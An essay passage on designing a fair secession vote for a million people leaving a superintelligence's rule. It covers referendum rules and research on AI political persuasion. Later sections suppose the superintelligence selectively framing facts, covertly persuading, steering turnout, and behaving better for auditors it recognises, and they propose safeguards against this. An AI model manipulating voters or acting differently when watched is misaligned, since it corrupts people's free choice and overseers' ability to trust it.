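The million would also have to decide which individuals can vote. New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, restricted its independence votes mainly to indigenous Kanaks and long-term residents. The million could use a residence date from before the campaign, so that neither side could move supporters in. They would also have good reason to lower the voting age to sixteen, as Scotland did for its 2014 independence referendum. With 10,000 births a year, this would add about 20,000 voters, who would live with the result for longest.

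### Alberta's 37 words

On 19 October 2026 Albertans had to choose whether Alberta should "remain a province of Canada" or its government should begin the constitutional steps needed before the province could hold a second, binding vote on separation (Elections Alberta, *Referendum*). The full question was 37 words long, and the result was not binding.

The Angus Reid Institute's *Alberta Separation* (2026) reports a survey of 800 Albertans in May 2026, in which 51 per cent found the official question confusing. On that wording, 35 per cent would have started the process of separation and 60 per cent would have stayed. When asked simply whether Alberta should leave or stay, only 30 per cent chose to leave. So at least one in seven of those who backed starting the process did not choose to leave when asked directly.

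The official count in Alberta's referendum was 1,556,316 votes (74.9 per cent) for staying and 520,233 for starting the process, according to Lavallee-Koenig (2026) in *Alberta referendum official results*. Turnout was 70.4 per cent, the highest in a provincewide vote since at least 1975, according to Farrell (2026) in *Final numbers in*. In one electoral district, Drayton Valley–Devon, 45 per cent voted to start the process.

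The wording makes the 25 per cent hard to interpret, though it can't explain so heavy a defeat. BNN Bloomberg's *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026) quotes a former premier, Jason Kenney, who put committed separatists at 6 to 8 per cent of Albertans and thought the rest of the 25 per cent wanted to send a message. Keith Wilson, a leader of the separatist movement, drew a similar conclusion. ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026) reports that he told the Associated Press at least a quarter of Albertans feel the province "needs to be treated better", which is a much weaker demand than independence.

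### What counts as a clear question

Quebec had faced the same difficulty. In 1980 its government asked voters for a mandate to negotiate sovereignty and an economic association with Canada, and promised a second vote on any agreement. In 1995 it asked whether Quebec should become sovereign after offering Canada a new partnership. Bossacoma Busquets (2019), in *Morality and Legality of Secession*, notes that more Quebecers supported sovereignty when the question about it was vaguer.

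Canada's government then asked the country's Supreme Court whether Quebec could leave unilaterally. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the judges drew on four principles behind the constitution: federalism, democracy, the rule of law and respect for minorities. They found that Quebec had no such right, but that the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate if "a clear majority" voted to leave "on a clear question". The judges left it to politicians to decide what counts as clear.

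Parliament responded with the Clarity Act of 2000, under which the House of Commons judges whether the question and the majority are clear. The House must judge the question before the vote, and it may not accept one that only seeks a mandate to negotiate or one that mixes leaving with other arrangements such as a partnership. Alberta's question would probably have failed this test, because someone could choose the second option and still intend to vote against separation later.

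Bossacoma Busquets discusses critics who think the Act confuses a clear question with a radical one. Many Quebecers wanted more power inside a looser Canada, and a government could ask about that clearly. A third option on the ballot would let them choose this, but Beaulac points out that an option could then win with barely a third of the vote. A runoff between the two leading options would solve that problem.

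Scotland dealt with suspicions about wording more simply, by having an independent body review the question. Its government proposed to ask voters, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Electoral Commission recommended dropping "Do you agree that", which might have nudged people towards agreeing, and the government accepted the change.

A short question isn't enough if the people who want to leave disagree about which technology the new state should use. Suppose 35 per cent of voters would leave only if the new state used nothing beyond ordinary software, 25 per cent would leave only if it could buy AI services from across the border, and 40 per cent want to stay. A question about governing the region "without advanced AI" could win 60 per cent, because each of the first two groups might think its own plan would follow. But neither plan has a majority, so the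 region would vote to stay if the question specified either one.

The organisers should therefore settle the plan before the vote. Under the constitution of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean federation of two islands, Nevis can vote on leaving only after its assembly has had detailed proposals for the island's future constitution for at least six months. If the million published a constitution that named the permitted technology, they could ask voters whether the region should become independent under it or remain in the AI-run order. Voters could mark "leave" or "stay", so that neither side has the advantage of "yes".

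### Counting voters who stay at home

The percentage of votes for leaving can give a misleading idea of how many people support it. In an electorate of 700,000, a 60 per cent vote to leave on a turnout of 50 per cent represents 210,000 people, or 30 per cent of the total. A 52 per cent vote to leave on a turnout of 94 per cent represents about 342,000 people, or 49 per cent.

Four votes show how differently the rules can work.

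| Vote | Share needed to leave | Voted to leave | Turnout | Leave voters as a share of the electorate | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 1995 | More than half | 49.4% | 93.5% | 45% | Quebec stayed in Canada |
| Nevis, 1998 | Two-thirds | 61.8% | About 58% | About 35% | Nevis stayed in the federation |
| Montenegro, 2006 | 55%, with turnout of at least half | 55.5% | 86.5% | 48% | Montenegro became independent |
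| New Caledonia, 2021 | More than half | 3.5% | 43.9% | 1.5% | New Caledonia stayed French, and the dispute continued |

If Montenegro and Nevis had swapped voting rules, Nevis would have left and Montenegro would have stayed. Montenegro met its own threshold by only about 2,000 votes. If support had been one percentage point lower, independence would have failed despite a clear majority in favour. Bossacoma Busquets thinks this could easily have led to conflict.

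New Caledonia's figure reflects a boycott. A 1998 agreement allowed the territory up to three votes on independence. Support was 43 per cent in 2018 and 47 per cent in 2020. Independence parties then asked France to postpone the third vote because many Kanak families were mourning relatives who had died of Covid-19. France refused, and the parties told their supporters not to vote. In the fourteen months between the second and third votes, the share of registered voters choosing independence fell from about 40 per cent to 1.5 per cent, though few people can have changed their minds. France treated the matter as settled, but the independence parties never accepted the result. The dispute over who belongs in the electorate also continued. In 2024, more than a dozen people died in riots over a French plan to let more recent arrivals vote in local elections.

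A minimum turnout of 50 per cent would have cancelled the 2021 vote, which might have been better than a result that half the territory rejected. But the same rule can let opponents of secession win by staying at home. In an example from the Venice Commission, a European body that advises on constitutional law, 48 per cent of the electorate supports a proposal, 5 per cent opposes it and 47 per cent doesn't intend to vote. The proposal passes easily if the opponents vote, because turnout is 53 per cent, but fails if they stay at home, because turnout is then only 48 per cent.

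A minimum number of votes for leaving avoids this, because an opponent gains nothing by staying at home. The rule might require both a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40 per cent of the electorate. Under that rule, Montenegro would have passed and Nevis would have failed. But the rule counts everyone who is ill, away or indifferent as a vote for the existing government. Scotland had such a rule in 1979 for a vote on creating its own assembly. Most of those who voted were in favour, but they made up less than 40 per cent of the electorate, and the resulting bitterness helped persuade later governments to drop the rule.

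### Simple and larger majorities

One argument for a simple majority is that it gives every vote equal weight. If leaving requires 60 per cent, 41 per cent of voters can defeat the other 59, so each vote to stay counts for more than a vote to leave. The philosopher Charles Taylor campaigned against Quebec's sovereignty in both referendums, yet thought that half the votes plus one should be enough if the question was clear. Quebec passed a law in 2000 that sets the same standard.

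A threshold can also be so high that people ignore it. In 1990 the Soviet Union passed a law requiring two-thirds of a republic's permanent residents to support secession. The law also let a tenth of the republic's voters force another vote within five years. The republics all left outside that law, without the negotiated settlement it was supposed to produce.

Supporters of a larger majority reply that secession is much harder to reverse than an ordinary law. Voters can replace a narrowly elected government at the next election, but a region that leaves by one vote may never be able to return. Bossacoma Busquets argues that a people can't keep seceding and reuniting as opinion shifts, and that most countries already make it harder to change a constitution than to keep it. Canada's judges gave this view some support when they wrote that democracy "means more than simple majority rule", though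 they didn't say how large a majority secession would need.

A supermajority requirement favours whatever order already exists. Suppose a region needs 60 per cent to leave an AI-run order and would also need 60 per cent to join one. If 55 per cent of people in each of two regions prefer human government, a region that started under the superintelligence stays under it, as the 45 per cent minority prefers, while a region that started under human rule keeps it. The result depends more on each region's history than on what its people want. This bias is hard to defend if the superintelligence took over gradually without a vote, but easier to defend if people chose the existing order by the same large majority.

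Beran can't easily accept a requirement for more than a simple majority. He thinks majority rule is the only method consistent with voluntary association, and he values it because it reduces the number of people in a state they reject. If 59 per cent of the region's voters wanted to leave and the rule required 60, 413,000 people would have to stay in a state they had rejected for the sake of 287,000 who preferred it. Beran's theory also lets the separatists choose the area, so he can't rely on the state to choose a sensible one.

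Wellman also asks only for a majority in the territory. He argues that denying a region the right to leave unilaterally is worse, since 1 per cent of its people could then stop the other 99 from leaving. This shows that requiring unanimity would be absurd, but not that 51 per cent is enough. His theory also depends on what states can do, so he could accept a higher threshold if a new state would break down without broad support. He would need evidence for that, but Montenegro has managed well since its narrow vote.

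Ethiopia's 1995 constitution requires a two-thirds vote for secession in the group's legislative council, but only a simple majority in the referendum that follows. The federal government has three years after the council's vote to hold the referendum. If it passes, the federal government must hand over its powers and divide the assets. No group has ever seceded this way, so nobody knows whether a federal government would allow it.

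Bossacoma Busquets proposes something similar, with a large majority of elected representatives needed both to call the vote and to act on it. This prevents hopeless referendums and still counts citizens' votes equally. It would suit a region with an established parliament, but the million may have no elected representatives when they first ask to leave, in which case they would have to begin with a vote of the people.

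### Two votes, some years apart

A second vote can show whether a majority lasts. Bossacoma Busquets also suggests letting a region leave after one large majority or after simple majorities in successive referendums. Some invented figures show what this would achieve. Suppose support for leaving has a usual level but drifts around it, staying within two percentage points about two-thirds of the time. Suppose also that the two votes are far enough apart for the drift in one to have no effect on the other. If support follows a bell curve, the chances of a vote to leave are:

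| Usual support for leaving | One vote, more than half needed | Two votes, more than half needed each time | One vote, 55% needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 31% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 52% | 84% | 71% | 7% |
| 55% | 99% | 99% | 50% |

With a single vote, a region that would usually prefer to stay has nearly a one in three chance of leaving. Requiring two votes cuts that chance to one in ten and hardly affects a region where 55 per cent support leaving. A 55 per cent threshold is even better at preventing accidental exits, but it would nearly always stop a region from leaving when 52 per cent steadily want to.

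The first vote would start the million's ten-year trial of self-rule, and the second would take place in its final year. Authority would pass to the region only if it had met the agreed standards and a majority still wanted independence. By the second vote, people would have been treated in human-run hospitals and would know what they were choosing.

The electorate would change during the trial. About 100,000 people, roughly one voter in seven, would reach voting age. Some opponents of leaving might also move to another part of the AI-run order. If 60,000 of the 280,000 who voted to stay did so and nothing else changed, support for leaving would rise from 60 to 66 per cent. People who moved out after the first vote should therefore keep their right to vote in the second, particularly if they left because they needed medical treatment.

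Requiring two votes is a safeguard only if secessionists can't keep holding votes until they win. In Canada, repeated referendums became known as the "neverendum". If support for secession were usually 49 per cent, secessionists would have an 84 per cent chance of winning at least one of five votes. Jacques Parizeau, who led Quebec's government in 1995, compared a majority for independence to a lobster trap, easy to enter and impossible to leave.

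A fixed interval between votes is more reliable than a politician's promise not to hold another. Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith, said after the 2026 vote that she would not call another on separation while in office, but separatist leaders said they would carry on, and her promise can't bind her successor. In Scotland, the governing party talked of waiting a long time after losing in 2014, but changed its mind when the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union and 62 per cent of Scottish voters chose to remain. Northern Ireland's 1998 settlement requires at least seven years between votes on joining the Republic of Ireland. The million might need a longer gap and an exception for a major change, such as the replacement of the superintelligence by a very different system.

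### A guaranteed way back

If the region could return, leaving would be less final, and the case for requiring a larger majority would be weaker. Beran's theory lets a district stay in the old state when the rest of a region leaves, but it is less clear that a district could demand to rejoin decades later. On Gauthier's view, nobody has a claim to an unwilling partner, so the remaining order could refuse to take the region back. The million should therefore ask the superintelligence for a binding promise of readmission before they leave, and a benevolent one would have good reason to agree.

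The promise would have to bind the new state too. Its leaders would lose their jobs if the region returned, so they might keep putting off a vote on returning. The new state's constitution could require one whenever, say, a fifth of voters signed a petition, with the same minimum interval as for any other repeat vote.

Being able to return to AI government would not make secession fully reversible, because some people might already have died without the superintelligence's medicine. Returning could be even harder to undo. After forty years back under AI government, the region might have no human doctors or judges left, which could make it impractical to leave again. Anyone who wants a larger majority for secession because it is hard to reverse should then want one for returning too. It would be better to keep both choices open by requiring a simple majority in each of two votes to move in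 either direction, and by having the superintelligence promise to maintain a reserve of trained people after a return.

### A new vote for each generation

Eventually, most of the people living with a decision to secede will have had no part in making it. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years. He concluded that a constitution should lapse after that time unless the living renewed it.

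People in rich countries now live longer, but the million would face the same problem. With 10,000 births a year and a stable population, thirty years after the first vote about 300,000 of the region's 700,000 voters would have joined the electorate since. A theory based on the consent of living people, such as Beran's, gives these new voters a strong claim to a vote of their own. Wellman doesn't base the state's authority on consent, so he could let the first result stand until a majority wanted to reopen the question.

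Holding a vote every five years might discourage people from training for jobs that take years to learn. A student deciding whether to spend twelve years becoming a surgeon would want to know that the region will still need human surgeons when she qualifies. If fewer people trained, the region could lose its ability to govern itself without ever choosing to return. Holding votes about thirty years apart would give people most of a working life between them. But someone who turned eighteen just after one vote would be about 48 at the next, which is a good reason to allow earlier votes by petition.

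The same rule should apply to the AI-run order that remains. Children born there will not have chosen to live under a superintelligence, just as the children of the million who left will not have chosen to live without one. If only the region that left had to hold repeated votes on changing governments, regions could rejoin the AI-run order but no more could leave it.

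## Whether the votes would be informed and free

A region could hold two votes ten years apart, count every ballot correctly and still secede because its voters misunderstood the choice or voted out of fear. Medical and research ethics has the most developed account of when a person's consent is valid, and much of it applies to voting.

### What valid consent requires

The Belmont Report, a US government commission's 1979 guide to research on human subjects, requires that people receive the relevant information, understand it, and agree without coercion or undue influence. Philosophers often add that people must have a real alternative. Joseph Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit with just enough food to keep him alive, who can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but otherwise has no control over his life.

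A patient can give informed consent to an anaesthetic without knowing how it works, but she has to know its main risks and what will happen if she refuses it. Similarly, the million would not need deep knowledge, but they would need to know roughly how many more people would die each year, which technology the new state would keep, who could still cross the border for treatment and whether the region could return. In the earlier invented example, leaving caused 4,000 extra deaths a year. A voter who thought it would cause 20 would not have understood the choice, even if she knew a lot about constitutions.

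If only the superintelligence can treat a woman's illness, and independence would close the border, she has no real alternative to staying under its government. An open border would make her vote freer and protect her if her side lost. People who want human government could also lack an alternative, for example if the superintelligence refused to recognise any new state.

Coercion is harder to identify, because threats and warnings can use the same words. Suppose an employer tells his staff that the factory will close if they vote for a union. This is a warning if he couldn't afford to keep it open, and a threat if he would close it only to keep the union out. A superintelligence that truthfully predicts more deaths if a region secedes is giving a warning. If it said it would then stop treating the region's children, that would be a threat, at least if it owes them treatment.

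A secret ballot normally protects voters from retaliation. But after decades of governing people, a superintelligence could probably guess how most of them voted. A benevolent one would never punish anybody for their vote, but voters who aren't certain of that may vote to stay just to be safe. The superintelligence could reduce this fear by guaranteeing in advance which services everyone would keep after either result.

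The last requirement is freedom from manipulation. Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning by deceiving them, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. This distinction may not settle the matter, because honest persuasion might also do harm. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that a sufficiently intelligent AI could be superhumanly persuasive using only true evidence about what is in people's interests.

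Few ordinary elections would meet all these requirements, since many voters know little about the policies they vote for. A vote on secession can reasonably be held to a higher standard, because it is harder to reverse and lives depend on it. But a standard that no vote could meet would keep the million where they are, even if no one had shown that they wanted to stay.

### How far AI can move voters

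In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with an AI model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The experiments covered 707 issues, 19 models and more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence changed ratings more than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

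Lin and colleagues studied real elections for a 2025 paper in *Nature*. According to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, two months before the 2024 US election they randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to chatbots that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The American effects may have been smaller because people are harder to move when they already have firm views of the candidates. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* adds that the American conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

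AI is also more persuasive than skilled humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours in paid preparation. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the experimenters limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

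These experiments paid people to have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use instead. They gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up. Other participants used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. That single conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight weeks of quiet persuasion.

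| Experiment | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British issues | 9.4 points on average, and an estimated 15.9 for the most persuasive design | 36 to 42% of one model's effect remained after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, national elections | 1.5 to 3.9 points in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland | Weaker but still present after a month in the US |
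| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against expert humans | 12.9 points for AI and 7.3 for humans, among people who took part in the follow-up | 1.9 points for AI and no detectable effect for humans after 5 to 10 months |
| Velez and colleagues, one open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | Not measured |
| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | Not measured |

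Persuasive AI can be inaccurate. In the British experiments, fact-checkers rated 81 per cent of the AI's claims as accurate, but the figure for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to concentrate on facts, apparently because it ran short of true ones. The number of claims a model made mattered most to how persuasive it was. Lying did not explain the effect, since telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Listeners were very bad at telling which claims were false. In the contest with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

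### When the persuader is also the government

Suppose 420,000 of the region's 700,000 voters intend to leave, and the superintelligence tries to change their minds. Velez and colleagues estimate that covert persuasion would shift a yes-or-no vote by one percentage point, which could be due to chance, and that the open conversation would shift it by 21. Only the larger shift would overturn the majority for leaving.

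If one in a hundred of the 420,000 switched, 59 per cent of the region would still vote to leave, but if 21 in a hundred did, support would fall to 47 per cent and the region would stay. If the effect faded as much before polling day as it did after the contest with debaters, only about 12,000 people would still have switched, and 58 per cent would vote to leave.

These figures probably overstate how much one conversation could sway a vote on secession, because people care more about who governs them than about basic income. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds little sign that AI has swayed real elections. In one campaign for the 2026 US midterms, only 1.7 per cent of the voters who received texts from a chatbot replied. Tadepalli concludes that AI can't make people listen,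 even though it can win a debate.

The million already listen to the superintelligence, however. It treats their illnesses and answers their questions, and during a campaign many of them would ask it about independence. The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never heard it mention the subject. Velez and colleagues also found that people who had used it were less willing to keep using it, which gives a company a commercial reason to avoid covert persuasion. A superintelligence that governs everyone lacks that reason, because its users have no competitor to switch to.

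A superintelligence could also influence who votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. In a region that prefers leaving by 52 to 48 per cent, the vote to leave would fail if 80 per cent of its opponents turned out and only 70 per cent of its supporters did. A superintelligence could cause this by encouraging only the opponents to vote, without changing anyone's opinion.

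We have assumed that the superintelligence is benevolent and competent, so it presumably wouldn't lie, but it would still have to choose which truths to mention. It could tell a father about the children whom human doctors would fail to save, or about the satisfaction people have found in running their own towns. Both might be accurate, and he might vote differently depending on which he heard. Existing models don't choose neutrally when the subject is AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the models' salary estimates by about 10 per cent. A superintelligence might have no such bias, but voters would have trouble confirming that.

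Persuading voters with true reasons doesn't make their vote unfree. If the superintelligence persuades 88,000 people that a human government would let their children die, and this is true, they have learned something important. The worry is that the same system could have persuaded a different 88,000 people to leave. The result would then reflect the system's choice of facts as much as the voters' judgement, and a vote on whether it should govern would depend on its goals.

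### Human campaigners in Alberta

Even without AI in the campaign, voters would be subject to other influences. Ross, Steel and colleagues (2026), in *Alberta's Referendum, Online*, examined posts on five social media platforms from roughly the 20 months before the province's October vote. About half of all engagement (likes, shares and comments) went to 114 accounts. Of these, the 66 that argued for independence received about eight times as much engagement as the 29 that argued for staying in Canada. Unlike elected politicians, these influencers did not have to answer to voters.

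A separate investigation, *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026), found 20 inauthentic YouTube channels that used Albertans' real grievances to promote secession and annexation by the United States. The channels had nearly 40 million views. Google's AI summaries and ChatGPT did little to correct this, since they gave unpredictable or conflicting answers about half the time when asked what separation would mean.

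Polls during this period showed that about two-thirds of Albertans wanted to stay, and about three-quarters of voters then chose to do so. So a small group of campaigners can badly distort what people see online without winning the vote. But Albertans had lived in Canada all their lives and had newspapers, politicians and neighbours to tell them what they might lose by leaving, whereas the million would get most of their information from the superintelligence. If it stopped informing them, a few campaigners could have much more influence over them than the 114 accounts had in Alberta.

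### Choosing between a familiar life and an unknown one

Accurate information may not be enough if people can't imagine one of the options. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. A childless woman can't know what being a mother will be like for her. She can't simply rely on her present preferences either, since motherhood may replace them.

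Paul thinks this undermines the usual way of making a big decision, which is to imagine each outcome, judge how good it would be and allow for how likely it is. She suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover the new life and who they would become.

Paul was writing about personal decisions, but her problem also applies to people who have never lived without AI. They know what the superintelligence's hospitals are like, but not what life is like without them. Similarly, parents who have never seen a child with diphtheria can find it hard to appreciate the vaccine. The million also can't know from experience whether they would find self-government satisfying or exhausting. Governing themselves might even turn them into people who value self-government, as motherhood might change the woman.

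The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has replied that people can estimate how good an unfamiliar life would be from the evidence of those who have lived it. This works fairly well for parenthood, because there are billions of parents to ask. The million could draw on histories, novels and perhaps some very old people who remember human government. They could also visit other countries run by humans, if any still existed.

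Some of what matters to voters doesn't depend on what a life feels like. People have good reason to avoid dying of leukaemia without having experienced it, and they can learn the number of extra deaths from a forecast. Someone may also want human government because she thinks people are entitled to rule themselves, whether or not she would enjoy it. Paul's problem therefore affects voters who ask "Would I be happier?" much more than those who vote on survival or principle.

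The problem counts against votes to stay as well as votes to leave. People who vote to stay know what they are getting, but a voter who can't judge how good self-government would be can't tell whether AI rule is better or worse. She might reasonably vote to stay because she is content and doesn't want to take the risk, but that isn't an informed judgement that the superintelligence governs better in the ways she cares about.

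Her contentment may itself be a product of her situation. The philosopher Jon Elster compared some preferences to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did. The widows were hardly healthier, but they seem to have learned not to expect better.

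People get used to good services as well as bad ones. Around 1990, the economists Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo asked Californian electricity customers to choose among combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of customers with a reliable supply preferred the combination they already had, as did about 58 per cent of those with far more power cuts. Fewer than 6 per cent of each group wanted what the other had. The million's wish to keep the superintelligence's medicine, or their descendants' contentment without it, could likewise come partly from being used to what they have.

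A wish to leave can be suspect too. Elster also described people who want something mainly because they can't have it. A young man with no experience of the routine work of self-government, such as council meetings about drains, may find it exciting because he can't have it.

These doubts don't justify ignoring a vote. Circumstances shape almost everyone's preferences, so a superintelligence allowed to discard preferences with a suspicious origin could discard any result. The philosopher Serene Khader argues that when people seem to have adapted to bad conditions, outsiders should work out with them what they want rather than decide for them. Doubts about whether the million people have enough experience are a reason to give them more, whichever way they are leaning.

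### Safeguards for the campaign

The simplest safeguard would be for the superintelligence to say nothing about independence. This would stop it from steering the result, but it would also keep voters from learning what it knows. A surgeon who foresees a serious complication but stays quiet to avoid influencing the patient has not respected the patient's choice. Silence would also leave voters to rely on campaigners like those in Alberta.

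Restricting the superintelligence to factual answers may not reduce its influence much. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes conversations between people and an AI about conspiracy theories. When the AI had no instruction to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, people's belief in the theories still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when it was told to persuade. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. Disclosure and a factual tone are worth having for other reasons, but they don't make an AI neutral.

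Each campaign could have the same AI system and the same amount of computing power, to keep the information AI gives voters while trying to balance its influence. The system should be the same because *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found consistent differences in persuasiveness among seven leading models, all of which were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements. The campaigns could also agree to limit the AI to human speed and length, a restriction that has removed its advantage over trained debaters.

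The same superintelligence would write the cases for and against independence, and the million would have no easy way to tell whether it had worked equally hard on both. Discussing their contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever supplies a persuasive AI could tilt the outcome even if everyone has equal access to it. A warning about bias would help only a little. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), telling people that an AI was biased against their party made it 23 to 28 per cent less persuasive. Such a warning could also lead voters to discount a true forecast about their children's chances of survival.

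A human-run assembly, with members chosen by lot, would give some people several months to hear and discuss evidence and question witnesses without relying on either campaign. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and 66 per cent of voters agreed the following year to remove the constitutional ban. An assembly for the million could write the summary that every voter receives, including the best case for each side.

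But an assembly mainly informs its own members. In 2004, after nearly a year of study, a citizens' assembly in British Columbia voted 146 to 7 for a new electoral system. In a 2005 referendum, 58 per cent of the province's voters supported it, just short of the required 60, and in a second referendum in 2009, 39 per cent did. The assembly for the million would also depend on the superintelligence for much of its evidence. It would need human experts who could question that evidence, and such experts may be as scarce as human surgeons.

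The remaining safeguard is to let people live without advanced AI before they vote. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale by paying Americans to give up Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The participants became slightly happier but knew less about the news, which is a drawback before a vote. When the experiment ended, they used Facebook less and valued it less, so going without it had changed their judgement.

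Four weeks without the superintelligence would mostly teach the million people how unpleasant it is to lose something they depend on. They would have the waiting lists of a human-run state, but not its trained doctors or the satisfaction of having built it. The ten-year trial would give them a much better idea of life in such a state before the second vote, and would also test whether they could govern themselves.

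A long trial has its own bias, because the people human government failed most badly would be dead and unable to vote against it. Many of the survivors would have grown used to it, as the Californians had to their power cuts. The organisers could partly correct for this by giving voters an independent count of the deaths and hearing from both bereaved families and people who were glad of the change.

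Under a workable plan, the superintelligence would publish its forecasts for both outcomes a year before each vote, and the assembly would question it in public and write the summary for voters. For the last six months, the superintelligence would answer questions about independence only by referring people to those documents, unless it had to correct a dangerous error. Much of its earlier influence would have time to fade, and everyone would still have the facts.

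Somebody would have to check that the superintelligence kept to this. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot tells people, so outsiders can look for it. Human auditors could ask the superintelligence the same questions every day from volunteers' accounts on both sides and publish any differences in its answers. It might recognise the auditors and behave better with them, so they would also need a random sample of ordinary conversations, which voters could agree to donate.
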